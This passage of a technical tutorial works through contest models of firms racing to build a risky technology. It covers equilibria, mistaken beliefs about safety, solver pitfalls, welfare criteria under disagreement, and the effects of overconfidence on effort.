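A firm that is more likely to win makes its technology safer, because it has more to lose from a disaster.

For performance, the calculation is almost the same as in the simple contest. An extra unit raises firm 1's chance of winning by Xp₂/(Xp₁ + Xp₂)², and firm 1 values a win at σ₁, because it gets the prize only if there is no disaster. Firm 1 therefore stops where σ₁·Xp₂/(Xp₁ + Xp₂)² = r, and firm 2 stops where σ₂·Xp₁/(Xp₁ + Xp₂)² = r. The two left-hand sides are equal, so σ₁·Xp₂ = σ₂·Xp₁, which means

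q₁/q₂ = σ₁/σ₂

The firms compete as in the prize contest, except that each firm's belief about the safety of its own technology replaces its belief about the prize.

If both firms believe A is 10, they are identical, so each wins half the time. Believed safety is 1 − √(0.2/5) = 0.8. Each firm uses 1 unit of compute on performance and 0.4 on safety, and expects a payoff of 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.12.

Now suppose firm 2 believes that A is 40, while firm 1 still believes the true value. We start from q₁ = 0.5, compute both believed safeties, and use them to get a new q₁ = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂). We then repeat with the new value.

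| Round | q₁ at the start | Firm 1's believed safety | Firm 2's believed safety | New q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.4706 |
| 2 | 0.4706 | 0.794 | 0.903 | 0.4679 |
| 3 | 0.4679 | 0.793 | 0.903 | 0.4676 |
| 4 | 0.4676 | 0.793 | 0.903 | 0.4676 |

The budgets follow from q₁. Total performance is σ₁q₂/r = 0.793 × 0.532 / 0.2 = 2.11, and the firms split it in proportion to their chances of winning. Firm 1's safety s satisfies 1 + s = √(10 × 0.4676 / 0.2) = 4.84, so s is 3.84 and the firm spends 0.384 on safety.

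| | Both firms, if both believe A = 10 | Firm 1, believing A = 10 | Firm 2, believing A = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance compute | 1 | 0.987 | 1.124 |
| Safety compute | 0.4 | 0.384 | 0.233 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| Believed safety of own technology | 80% | 79.3% | 90.3% |
| Believed payoff | 0.12 | 0.097 | 0.209 |

Firm 2 spends about 40% less on safety than it would with accurate beliefs, yet it thinks its technology is safer. At the true A, the outcome is safe with probability 70% if firm 2 wins. Firm 2 also thinks a win is worth more, so it spends more on performance. The firms disagree about A by a factor of four, but this makes only a modest difference to how hard they race.

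The iteration in the first table is a shortcut that solves the two firms' conditions together, while the five-step procedure holds the rival's budgets fixed and finds a full best response. Both methods reach the same budgets in this example. If both firms start at the equilibrium budgets for shared beliefs, 1 and 0.4, then in the first round firm 1 keeps its budgets and firm 2 moves to about 1.125 and 0.232. In the second round, firm 1 moves to 0.987 and 0.384. After that, the budgets change only in the third decimal place.

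A modeller can also measure progress by adding up how much each firm could still gain by switching to its best response. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) use this total in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*. The total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the run above, it falls from 0.016 at the start, all from firm 2, to 0.0001 after one round.

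### Checking the answer

To check firm 1's choice, hold firm 2's performance at 1.124 and try other budgets. This would mean searching over two numbers, but the safety formula already gives the best safety budget for any chance of winning. Putting it into firm 1's payoff and simplifying leaves

(√q₁ − √(r/A₁))² − r·Xp₁

as long as q₁ is above r/A₁, which is 0.02 for firm 1. Below that, the best safety budget is zero, so firm 1 can't win safely and just loses what it spends on performance.

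| Firm 1's performance compute | Its believed payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | −0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 0.987 | 0.097 |
| 1.5 | 0.078 |

Firm 1 can't do better than 0.987. The same check for firm 2 gives 0.209 at its equilibrium budget of 1.124, 0.208 at a budget of 1 or 1.25, and 0 if it leaves the race.

The payoff in the table falls before it rises. When both of firm 1's budgets are tiny, its chance of a safe win is roughly proportional to their product, so doubling both roughly quadruples the chance. Because of these increasing returns, a small effort in this range earns less than no effort. A solver that starts at a performance budget of 0.02 and moves in whichever direction raises the payoff would therefore cut the budget to zero and give quitting as firm 1's best choice, although the firm could earn 0.097 by staying.

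### A solution that is not an equilibrium

The two conditions, for safety and performance, have another solution near q₁ = 0.021. At q₁ = 0.0208, firm 1's believed safety is 1 − √(0.02/0.0208), or just under 0.02, and firm 2's is 0.929. Their ratio is 0.021, and so is q₁/q₂. (Use 0.02081 when checking, because the result is very sensitive to rounding.)

If a modeller starts a general equation solver near this point, the result is easy to mistake for an equilibrium. In that result, firm 1 spends about 0.002 on performance and 0.002 on safety, and firm 2 spends 0.095 on performance. Firm 1's expected payoff is −0.0004, so it would do better to leave the race. It would do much better still to spend 0.54 on performance and 0.55 on safety, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.50 if firm 2's spending on performance stayed at 0.095.

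The false solution appears because the conditions only require that a small change in either budget brings no gain. This is true at the top of a hill, but also at the bottom of a valley or on a saddle. The usual way to tell them apart is a second-order condition, which tests whether the payoff curves downward in every direction. For this example, the second derivatives reduce to a simple rule:

(odds of a safe outcome) × (odds of winning) > 1/4

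At the true equilibrium the product is 3.84 × 0.878 = 3.4 for firm 1 and 10.6 for firm 2, so both pass. At the false solution it is about 0.0004 for firm 1, so firm 1 fails. The problem shows up only when both budgets change together. Firm 1's payoff curves downward if it changes only one budget, so a modeller who tests the budgets separately will miss the problem.

The equations have a third and last solution near q₁ = 0.995, where firm 2 is the one that should either leave or spend much more. There is also no equilibrium in which one firm spends nothing, because its rival would then want to cut its own performance spending without limit. The race therefore has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that each firm picks definite budgets instead of choosing at random.

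The iteration from the first table does not settle at either false solution. Starting from q₁ = 0.021, it moves to 0.025, 0.107 and 0.380 and converges to 0.4676. Starting from 0.0207, it moves to 0.018 and then gives a negative probability of a safe outcome. This happens because the formula assumes that firm 1 buys some safety, but firm 1's best safety budget is zero (a corner solution) when its chance of winning is below 0.02.

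### Races that firms would rather leave

A solution can pass the second-order test and still not be an equilibrium. If both firms believe A is 10, as before, but the price of compute rises from 0.2 to 1.8, believed safety is 1 − √(1.8/5) = 0.4. Each firm uses 0.056 units of compute on performance and 0.067 on safety, at a total cost of 0.22. The product in the second-order test is 0.67, which is above 1/4, so a small change by either firm would lower its expected payoff. But each firm expects only a 20% chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.22 = −0.02, and it would do better to leave the race.

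This race has no pure-strategy equilibrium when the price is above the break-even level of 1.25. If one firm leaves, the other can win with almost no spending on performance, which tempts the first firm back in. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues suggest that when extreme parameter values make firms prefer not to produce, their model may have several pure-strategy equilibria or mixed-strategy equilibria, in which firms randomise. Their model doesn't let firms enter or leave the race, and they caution that it probably represents such cases poorly.

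The simple contest has the same problem if it is too decisive. When two equal firms compete for a prize of 1 and the rule raises efforts to a power μ before taking shares, setting the gain from extra effort equal to its cost gives an effort of μ/4 each. Each firm's payoff is then 1/2 − μ/4, which is negative when μ is above 2. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* that no pure equilibrium exists when every contestant's μ is above 2, however many contestants there are. They also show that as competition grows, contestants with μ above 1 drop out abruptly, their effort jumping from a substantial amount to zero.

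A minimum scale can make equilibrium spending jump too. *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (Klunover and Morgan, 2019) gives an example in which two firms that value the prize at 1 must each spend either nothing or at least some minimum amount. Both enter and spend a total of 0.98 when the minimum is 0.49, but neither enters when it is 0.51. The result depends on the assumption that a coin toss awards the prize if neither firm spends anything, which suits some contests but hardly a race to invent something. Whatever the rule, a modeller who sees spending jump after a tiny change in a parameter should check whether a firm has entered or left.

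### Best responses that never settle

Even when a contest has only one equilibrium, best responses may not lead to it. Suppose firm 1 believes the prize is worth 1 and firm 2 believes it is worth 6.25. Effort costs 1 per unit. The firms take turns responding, starting from an effort of 0.25 each, which would be the equilibrium if both believed the prize was worth 1.

- Firm 2's best response to 0.25 is √(6.25 × 0.25) − 0.25 = 1.
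- Firm 1's best response to 1 is √1 − 1 = 0.
- Firm 2 now has no best response, because any effort at all wins for certain and a smaller one is always cheaper. Suppose it spends 0.25.
- Firm 1's best response to 0.25 is 0.25, and the firms are back where they started.

This example is from Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, restated in terms of prizes instead of costs. The loop doesn't depend on firm 2 choosing 0.25 in the third step. If it spends about 0.00012 instead, the efforts climb back to 0.25 each and the loop repeats. By the formula in the previous section, there is an equilibrium in which firm 1 spends 0.119 and firm 2 spends 0.743, but this process never reaches it.

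Ghosh (2023) gives an example in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* in which best responses cycle even though neither player's effort ever drops to zero. Wärneryd (2018) showed in *Chaotic Dynamics in Contests* that best responses in repeated contests can even be chaotic, and suggests that this might help explain why people in contest experiments often fail to settle at the predicted efforts.

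Near the equilibrium, a small change in firm 1's effort changes firm 2's best response by (V₂ − V₁)/(2V₁) times as much, and a small change in firm 2's effort changes firm 1's best response by (V₁ − V₂)/(2V₂) times as much. Each full round of best responses multiplies a small error by the product of these two factors. Errors therefore grow if the product exceeds 1 in absolute value, which happens when one firm's believed prize is more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, times the other's.

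Ghosh and Goldberg report that their simulations converged whenever the ratio was below 6.25, but this threshold is slightly too high. With a ratio of 6, firm 2's equilibrium effort is 0.7347. If its effort starts at 0.74, it moves to 0.7291 and then to 0.7404, a little further from the equilibrium each time.

In the running example, the firms act as though the prizes were 0.793 and 0.903, a ratio of 1.14. Even if firm 2 thought safety was free, the ratio would be only 1.27. A large disagreement about safety productivity does not necessarily make the iteration unstable, but an equally large disagreement about the value of the prize might.

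If a solver does cycle, the simplest remedy is to move each firm only part of the way to its best response. If both firms in the loop above move half the distance in every round, firm 2's effort rises to 0.87, falls to 0.70, and then spirals in towards 0.743. Elkind and colleagues prove that the efforts converge for any number of unequal players if the players adjust continuously and the cost of effort rises at a constant or increasing rate. The efforts also converge with small enough steps if every player must make some minimum effort, however small. The steps may need to be smaller when there are more players or when their costs differ more. Elkind and colleagues also consider gradual adjustment more realistic, since a drug developer, for example, can only hire or dismiss researchers slowly.

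A firm could also adjust its effort in proportion to the slope of its payoff, instead of moving towards its best response. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021) proved that this method, gradient ascent, can be chaotic even when the step is as small as roughly one divided by the number of firms.

The simple contest can be solved without best-response iteration. Let X be the total effort. If a firm believes the prize is V and contributes a share q of X, an extra unit of effort gains it V·(1 − q)/X. Setting this equal to 1 gives q = 1 − X/V, or zero if that is negative, so every positive share falls as X rises. The equilibrium X is the one at which the shares add up to 1.

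With prizes of 1 and 6.25, a total effort of 0.5 gives shares of 0.5 and 0.92, which add up to more than 1. A total of 1 gives shares of 0 and 0.84, which add up to less than 1. Repeatedly halving the interval between these totals leads to the equilibrium total of 0.862, made up of efforts of 0.119 and 0.743. He and colleagues use this method, called bisection, for any number of contestants whose μ is at most 1. Contestants with μ between 1 and 2 make the problem harder, because for some totals they might either compete or stay out. The algorithm then has to try the possible combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with each such contestant.

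### When there is only one equilibrium

Simple contests often have a provably unique equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues cite the standard result that there is exactly one, even allowing for mixed strategies, when the share rule applies and each player's cost of effort rises at a constant or increasing rate. The result also holds when firms disagree about the prize, because believing the prize is higher affects a firm's choices in the same way as a lower cost of effort. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that the equilibrium is also unique when two players disagree about how effective their own efforts are.

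*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that if a contest has a strict pure equilibrium, meaning that each player would do worse by changing its effort at all, then it has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed. A modeller who finds such an equilibrium therefore does not need to search for others. The result holds even if the players are unequal, and it also rules out arrangements in which they follow shared recommendations to keep effort low.

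Coarse grids can break these guarantees. Suppose that two firms both believe the prize is worth 1, and that the solver considers only budgets in steps of 0.1. If its rival spends 0.2, a firm expects a payoff of 0.3 from spending either 0.2 or 0.3. If its rival spends 0.3, it expects 0.2 from either budget. No other budget on the grid does better in either case. All four combinations of 0.2 and 0.3 are therefore equilibria on the grid, although the only equilibrium without it is for each firm to spend 0.25. None of the four is strict, so they don't contradict the theorem. Which one the solver reports depends on where it starts and how it breaks ties.

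When the firms disagree, a grid can also remove the equilibrium. Klunover and Morgan take the contest with prizes of 1 and 2, whose equilibrium efforts are 2/9 and 4/9, and restrict both firms to efforts of 1/9, 0.2 or 2/3. If firm 1 spends 0.2, firm 2's best response is 2/3. Firm 1's best response to 2/3 is 1/9, firm 2's best response to 1/9 is 0.2, and firm 1's best response to 0.2 is 0.2, which restarts the cycle, so no pair of these efforts is an equilibrium. Klunover and Morgan also prove that when the two firms are identical, restricting their choices in this way always leaves an equilibrium close to the unrestricted one. A grid that worked well when the firms agreed may therefore fail once their beliefs differ.

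None of these theorems covers the race model of Jensen and colleagues in general. Its firms choose safety as well as effort, so their choices affect the value of winning for themselves and, under independent risks, for their rivals. We know that the running example has a single pure equilibrium only from a direct count of the solutions. For other parameter values, a modeller can start the solver from several very different sets of budgets and see whether it always reaches the same solution. Jensen and colleagues rarely found more than one equilibrium, except where payoffs jump. If a solver finds several, the beliefs alone don't determine what the firms will do.

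## Judging the outcome by the true parameters

Each firm chooses its budget according to its own beliefs. After solving the race, the modeller should therefore keep every budget fixed, replace the believed parameter values with the true ones, and recalculate the chances of winning, the safety and the payoffs. This step is easy to skip because a solver already reports a level of safety and a payoff for each firm, but those figures are calculated from the firm's beliefs and are usually wrong if the beliefs are.

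### The running example at the true A

When firm 1 correctly believes that A is 10 and firm 2 believes it is 40, firm 1 spends 0.987 units of compute on performance and 0.384 on safety, and firm 2 spends 1.124 and 0.233. Their chances of winning, 46.8% and 53.2%, depend only on performance, so recalculating them from the same spending with the true value of A doesn't change them. If the firms had disagreed about B, the productivity of performance research, recalculating with its true value would change them.

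Firm 1's believed safety of 79.3% is also its true safety. Firm 2 expected 90.3%, but at the true A its 0.233 units of safety compute buy odds of only 2.33, or 70.0%. Weighting by the chances of winning gives the true aggregate safety:

0.468 × 0.793 + 0.532 × 0.700 = 0.743

Firm 1's true payoff, its chance of a safe win minus the cost of its compute, is 0.371 − 0.2 × 1.371 = 0.097. Firm 2's is 0.372 − 0.2 × 1.357 = 0.101.

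Firm 2's actual budget buys a safety of 0.700. Putting A = 10 into the safety formula from the previous section, 1 − √(r/(Aq)), would wrongly give 0.806, which is the safety firm 2 would choose with the same chance of winning if it knew the truth.

The table compares this race with two others in which the firms agree. The true A is 10 throughout.

| | Both believe 10 | Firm 1 believes 10, firm 2 believes 40 | Both believe 40 |
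|---|---|---|---|
| True aggregate safety | 0.800 | 0.743 | 0.692 |
| Aggregate safety as firm 1 sees it | 0.800 | 0.743 | 0.900 |
| Aggregate safety as firm 2 sees it | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Firm 1's true payoff | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| Firm 2's true payoff | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| Firm 1's believed payoff | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.180 |
| Firm 2's believed payoff | 0.120 | 0.209 | 0.180 |

Firm 2 estimates aggregate safety at 0.920 because it applies A = 40 to both firms. It thinks firm 1's 0.384 units give safety odds of 15.3, so it regards its rival as even safer than itself.

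Firm 2's error leaves both firms worse off. Firm 1 made no mistake, but it loses 0.023 because firm 2's extra spending on performance reduces firm 1's chance of winning. Firm 2 loses 0.019, so it ends up slightly better off than firm 1. Firm 2 is more likely to win, but its wins are less likely to be safe, so each firm has about a 37% chance of a safe win. Firm 2 also spends a little less in total.

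Firm 2 cannot detect this from its own forecast, because its believed payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.209 when it becomes optimistic, while its true payoff falls. If both firms believe A is 40, even comparing their forecasts would not reveal a problem, because both expect 90% safety and a payoff of 0.18. The race is then less safe than when they disagree, and each firm's true payoff is less than half of what it expects.

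Because d is zero in this example, the payoffs leave out harm to people outside the race. The chance of a disaster rises from 20% with accurate beliefs to 26% when one firm is optimistic and 31% when both are. A modeller who cares about outsiders should therefore report aggregate safety next to the payoffs.

### When the analyst doesn't know the truth

In a worked example, the modeller can choose the true parameters, as Jensen and colleagues do, but an analyst studying a real race may not know A any better than the firms do. If A is really 40, firm 1 is the mistaken one, and the same budgets give an aggregate safety of 0.920 and true payoffs of 0.165 for firm 1 and 0.209 for firm 2. If both firms had known the true value, safety would have been 0.900 and each payoff 0.18.

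One solution is to judge each firm's payoff by that firm's own beliefs. By the usual Pareto principle, an outcome is then an improvement if every firm expects to gain from it. This avoids claiming to know better than the people who work on the technology. Economists already defer to people about their tastes, and someone could argue that they should defer to beliefs too, but Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) disagree in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, trading fruit benefits both, and nobody has any reason to talk them out of it. If two people bet on next year's oil price because they disagree about whether a high price is likely, both expect to gain, but they can't both be right.

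A race can work like that bet. In the earlier contest, each of two firms believes that it has the head start, spends 0.24 and expects a payoff of 0.36. If each must also pay an entry fee of 0.3, it still expects to gain 0.06, so both enter. But together they pay 1.08 for a prize worth 1, so they lose 0.08 whichever firm has the head start.

Another solution is for a planner, meaning whoever judges the outcome on society's behalf, to use a single best estimate of the parameters. Research on biased decisions usually does this and assumes that the planner knows the true probabilities. With a single estimate, the planner can rank any two outcomes and detect an error that all the firms share. But a good estimate is often hard to get, because the planner has the same data as the firms and the same trouble telling which belief is right.

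### Tests that don't require picking a belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a test for a planner who is sure that somebody is mistaken but doesn't know who. They illustrate it with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that it was, and Bob thought 10%. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35. But the $100 would only change hands, so together they would be $50 poorer whoever was right.

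Under their criterion, one outcome is better than another if total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. The reasonable beliefs are those of the people involved and all mixtures of those beliefs. In the running example, a mixture is a probability that A is 40 instead of 10. Expected welfare under a mixture is a weighted average of welfare at the two values, so it is enough to check A = 10 and A = 40. The table does this for the race as the firms play it and for two alternatives a planner might consider.

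| Budgets | Combined payoff if A = 10 | Combined payoff if A = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium when the firms disagree | 0.198 | 0.374 |
| Each firm spends 1 on performance and 0.4 on safety | 0.240 | 0.381 |
| Each firm spends 1 on performance and 0.225 on safety | 0.202 | 0.410 |

Both alternatives beat the equilibrium whichever firm is right, mainly because extra performance spending only moves the prize from one firm to the other, as the $100 did in the bet. The budgets in the middle row are also safer than the equilibrium at both values of A (80% against 74%, and 94% against 92%), so counting harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for them.

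Yet the test can't rank the two alternatives, because spending 0.4 on safety is better if A is 10 and spending 0.225 is better if A is 40. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their ranking is incomplete, and advise against intervening where the test neither supports an outcome nor rules one out. That default may not suit a dangerous technology, since it leaves the firms' choices in place when their beliefs about the danger matter most.

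The table weights the two firms equally. A second version of the criterion uses no weights, and an outcome fails it if, under each reasonable belief, some other outcome would help someone and hurt nobody. The pillow bet fails this version too. If Joe is right about the odds, the bet gains him an average of $80 at Bob's expense, so Bob could instead give him $80 and they could keep the pillow.

Gilboa and colleagues are more reluctant to overrule anyone. Their test requires that everyone prefer the new outcome by their own beliefs, and that they would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. In one of their examples, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but can't bear the risk alone. An investor who gives it only a 30% chance still finds the deal worth taking. The deal passes the test because both would also want it if they shared her estimate.

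The race with an entry fee of 0.3 fails the test because no shared belief about the head start would lead both firms to expect a gain. With a fee of 0.2 the race passes, because if both firms thought they were equally likely to have the head start, each would expect to gain 0.06.

In the running example, firm 1 would welcome a change from the race to spending of 1 and 0.4. Firm 2 would refuse it, because by its own belief it expects 0.209 from the race and only 0.191 after the change. Under the no-betting test, neither outcome is better than the other, whereas the change is an improvement under the test of Brunnermeier and colleagues. The no-betting test is therefore better for vetting deals that the firms themselves propose. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking the parties to a merger to present one belief under which they would all benefit. They think the case for such rules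 is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. The case seems at least as strong for firms whose failures would harm outsiders, because those outsiders never agreed to the firms' beliefs.

The two teams also disagree about which beliefs to consider. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider mixtures of the firms' beliefs. If both firms believe A is 40, the only mixture is 40, so a planner who uses their criterion calculates 90% safety when the true figure is 69%. They acknowledge that their test can miss shared errors, and they let the planner add other beliefs that the evidence supports. Gilboa and colleagues allow any belief, because when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong and all of them may be. But they point out that if someone adds to the model a possible future in which a deal brings everyone eternal bliss, a shared belief in that future would justify almost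 any deal.

In practice, the modeller has to limit the range of A. In the running example, spending 1 and 0.4 beats the equilibrium at every value of A from 1 to 60, but not at 70, where safety is so easy to achieve that the extra spending on it costs more than it is worth. The conclusion is therefore robust unless there is evidence that safety is that easy.

Facts that everyone accepts can also narrow the range of beliefs the planner must consider. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who know the average accident rate but each believe that accidents happen to other people, so none sees a need for a seat belt. The planner doesn't know whose belief is wrong, but under any belief that fits the agreed average, some of them crash, so a seat-belt law can pass the test. Similarly, firms might agree on how often projects like theirs fail while each thinks its own is the exception.

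Later work extends both approaches. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies how a planner should choose a belief when the individuals' models may all be distorted. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who can't settle on a single probability, and many people can't do so for an untried technology.

### Can a mistaken belief pay?

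In the running example, firm 2 would have done better with correct beliefs. In other models, a player can gain from a mistaken belief. In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, Kyle and Wang (1997) model two informed traders and find that an overconfident one can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than it would earn if it were rational itself. Overconfidence works as a commitment because the rational trader knows that the other will trade aggressively whatever happens, and so trades less.

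The symmetric prize contest offers no such reward. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to both firms, firm 1 knows this, and firm 2 believes it is worth v. Firm 2 wins with probability v/(1 + v) and spends v²/(1 + v)², so its true payoff is

v/(1 + v) − v²/(1 + v)² = v/(1 + v)²

Firm 2's true payoff is highest at v = 1, where it equals 0.25. It is 0.222 at both v = 0.5 and v = 2, so undervaluing the prize by half lowers firm 2's payoff as much as overvaluing it twofold. Firm 1 earns 1/(1 + v)², so it earns less the more optimistic firm 2 is.

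Heifetz and colleagues show that a small bias towards more effort helps the firm that holds it if the rival's effort harms that firm and the firm's extra effort makes the rival cut back. The symmetric two-firm contest fails the second condition, because the rival doesn't react to a small bias. Possajennikov (2009, *Commitment in symmetric contests*) proves more generally that committing to an effort in advance can't raise a player's payoff in two-player contests of this kind, though it can when there are more players.

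Adding a third firm changes the answer. If all three know that the prize is worth 1, each spends 2/9 and earns 0.111. If one believes it is worth 1.5 while the other two know the truth, the optimist spends 0.375, wins half the time and earns 0.125. Its rivals earn 0.0625 each. Suppose instead that each firm's owner chooses a manager based on the manager's belief about the prize, and that everyone sees the choices. In equilibrium, all three owners choose managers who believe the prize is worth 1.2, and each firm earns only 0.067. Kyle and Wang find a similar prisoner's dilemma, in which two funds both hire overconfident managers although both would do better if neither did.

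In an unequal contest, a biased belief can also raise a firm's true payoff, even with only two firms. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) shows that a favourite gains by committing to more effort than it would otherwise choose, and an underdog by committing to less. If the prize is really worth 2 to firm 2 and 1 to firm 1, firm 2 earns 0.889 with accurate beliefs and 0.938 if it thinks the prize is worth 3. With firm 2 accurate, firm 1 earns 0.111 if it is accurate too, and 0.125 if it thinks the prize is worth only 2/3, because firm 2 then exerts less effort.

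The race with safety spending lies in between. When firm 2 spends more on performance, firm 1 is less likely to win, so it buys less safety, values a win less and spends less on performance. Firm 2 can therefore gain from a very small overestimate of A. If it believes A is 11 when the true value is 10, its true payoff is 0.1201, against 0.12 with accurate beliefs, while firm 1's falls to 0.1175. If it believes A is 12, the gain disappears. If it believes A is 40, firm 1's lower spending raises firm 2's payoff by about 0.003, but firm 2's own misjudged budgets lower it by about 0.021.

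Wrongly believing that A is 11 can benefit a firm, but everyone is worse off if both firms make this mistake. Each then gets a payoff of 0.1176, which is slightly more than a firm would get by being accurate against a rival who believes 11, but less than the 0.12 each would get if both knew the truth. Aggregate safety also falls, from 0.800 to 0.794. These differences are tiny, so it would be hard to argue from this example that competition leads to serious optimism about safety.

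Where customers gain from competition, firms' payoffs are also only part of welfare. *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry* (Pires and Santos-Pinto, 2020) models two producers who choose when to enter a market, one of whom sometimes thinks its costs are low when they are high. Slight overconfidence makes that producer more likely to move first, which is an advantage, but also leads it to produce too much. Its profit can rise if the possible difference in costs is small, and its rival's profit falls. Consumers gain from the extra output, so total welfare can rise or fall. The race model has no consumers, so a modeller who thinks that users benefit from better performance would have to add that benefit before calling the extra spending a waste.

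All these gains depend on the rival knowing about the bias. If firm 1 believes that firm 2 is accurate, firm 1 spends 1 on performance and 0.4 on safety. Firm 2's best reply under the true parameters is to spend the same, so no mistaken belief can earn it more than 0.12. *What to maximize if you must* cites several models in which undistorted preferences are evolutionarily stable when players cannot observe each other's preferences. But it also gives an example in which biases survive when players observe each other's preferences imperfectly. A firm that wants its confidence to intimidate rivals therefore has a reason to advertise it, and the rivals have a reason to doubt the firm's claims.

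## Working out which way a wrong belief pushes effort

In the running example, firm 2's optimism about safety made it spend more on performance, but optimism does not always increase a firm's effort. The effect depends on which parameter the firm misjudges and how many rivals it has. The simple contest is enough to show the main cases.

### A prize that looks too big, or a cost that looks too small

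In the earlier example of known disagreement, firm 2 believed that a prize worth 1 was worth 2. It spent 0.444 and firm 1, which knew the truth, spent 0.222, whereas two accurate firms would have spent 0.25 each. The efforts are the same if firm 2 is right about the prize but believes that a unit of effort costs it 0.5 instead of 1, because doubling its perceived payoff turns this case into the first without changing its choices. *Confidence Management in Tournaments* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses this rescaling to treat differences in ability as differences in how much people value a promotion. The two errors multiply, so a firm that believes the prize is worth 2 and a unit of effort costs 0.5 acts as if the prize were worth 4.

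*Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) studies a player who underestimates his own cost of effort. He works harder and his unbiased opponent works less, but total effort rises, from 0.5 to 0.667 in our example.

A firm with accurate beliefs responds to a rival's increased spending by spending more if it is ahead and less if it is behind. Suppose the prize is worth 2 to firm 1 and 1 to firm 2, so that they spend 0.444 and 0.222. If firm 2 mistakenly values the prize at 1.5, it spends 0.367, and firm 1 raises its own spending to 0.490 to protect its lead.

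*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for effort when there are more than two firms. If p firms are active and V is a firm's believed prize, total effort X equals p − 1 divided by the sum of 1/V over the active firms. Each active firm's effort is X·(1 − X/V), and a firm stays out if its believed prize is below X.

When five firms all correctly value the prize at 1, each spends 0.16. If one of them instead believes the prize is worth 2, total spending X rises to 4/4.5 = 0.889. The optimist spends 0.494 and the others spend 0.099 each. If two of the five believe the prize is worth 2, X is 1. Each optimist spends 0.5, and the three accurate firms spend nothing. Each optimist expects a payoff of 0.5, but their true expected payoff is zero because together they spend the full value of the prize.

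### Overrating one's own productivity

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that overconfident people overestimate their chance of winning, but rarely overestimate the prize or underestimate the cost of the work. This is plausible for an election or a promotion, where everyone knows the stakes, but less convincing for a technology that nobody has built, because firms could easily misjudge the size of the prize too.

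In their model, each player believes that his own effort counts λ times as much as it really does, with λ above 1, and is right about everyone else's. If a firm spends x and its rivals spend R in total, it believes that its chance of winning is

P = λx/(λx + R)

Dividing the top and bottom of λx/(λx + R) by λ gives x/(x + R/λ). So a firm that thinks its own engineers are twice as productive as they really are behaves exactly like one that thinks its rivals' engineers are half as productive as they really are.

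For a prize v, an extra unit of effort seems to gain the firm vλR/(λx + R)², and the firm adds effort until this equals 1. Suppose there are n equal firms and each overrates itself by the same λ. Then R is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = λ(n − 1)v/(λ + n − 1)²

With v = 1, this gives the following efforts.

| λ | Effort per firm, two firms | Effort per firm, three firms | Effort per firm, five firms | Total effort, five firms |
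|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.055 | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.80 |

Effort rises with λ until λ reaches n − 1, then falls. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that this holds more generally, including when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. With two firms, n − 1 is 1, so any overconfidence the firms share reduces effort.

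To see why, rewrite the gain from an extra unit of effort as v·P(1 − P)/x. Setting this equal to 1 shows that each firm's effort is

x = v·P(1 − P)

or the prize times the believed chance of winning times the believed chance of losing. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. Confidence raises P, so it makes effort look more worthwhile to a firm that expects to lose, and less worthwhile to a firm that already expects to win.

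Two firms with accurate beliefs spend 0.25 each. If both become overconfident, with λ = 2, each believes that it would win two times in three at those efforts. Each then expects an extra unit of effort to gain only 0.89, less than it costs, so both cut back to 0.222. Each firm's true chance of winning is still one half, so its true payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.278.

Five firms with accurate beliefs spend 0.16 each, and each expects a one-in-five chance of winning. With λ = 2, each thinks its chance is one in three, and at that spending an extra unit of effort seems to gain 1.39. They therefore raise their spending to 0.222 each, or 1.11 in total for a prize worth 1. Each expects to earn 0.111, but its true expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.222 = −0.022. By the formula above, the believed payoff is always P − P(1 − P) = P², which is positive, so no firm sees a reason to leave.

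Firms that are right about the prize and their chances never spend more in total than the prize is worth. Overconfident firms can spend more than that, but only if there are more than four of them. With five firms, this happens when each overrates itself by a factor λ between about 1.53 and 10.5. With twenty firms, it is enough for each to overrate itself by 6%.

Each pair of numbers in the next table gives a firm's effort and then its true payoff when all the firms make the same twofold error.

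| What every firm believes | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.160, 0.040 |
| The prize is twice as big, or effort costs half as much | 0.500, 0 | 0.320, −0.120 |
| Its own effort counts twice as much | 0.222, 0.278 | 0.222, −0.022 |
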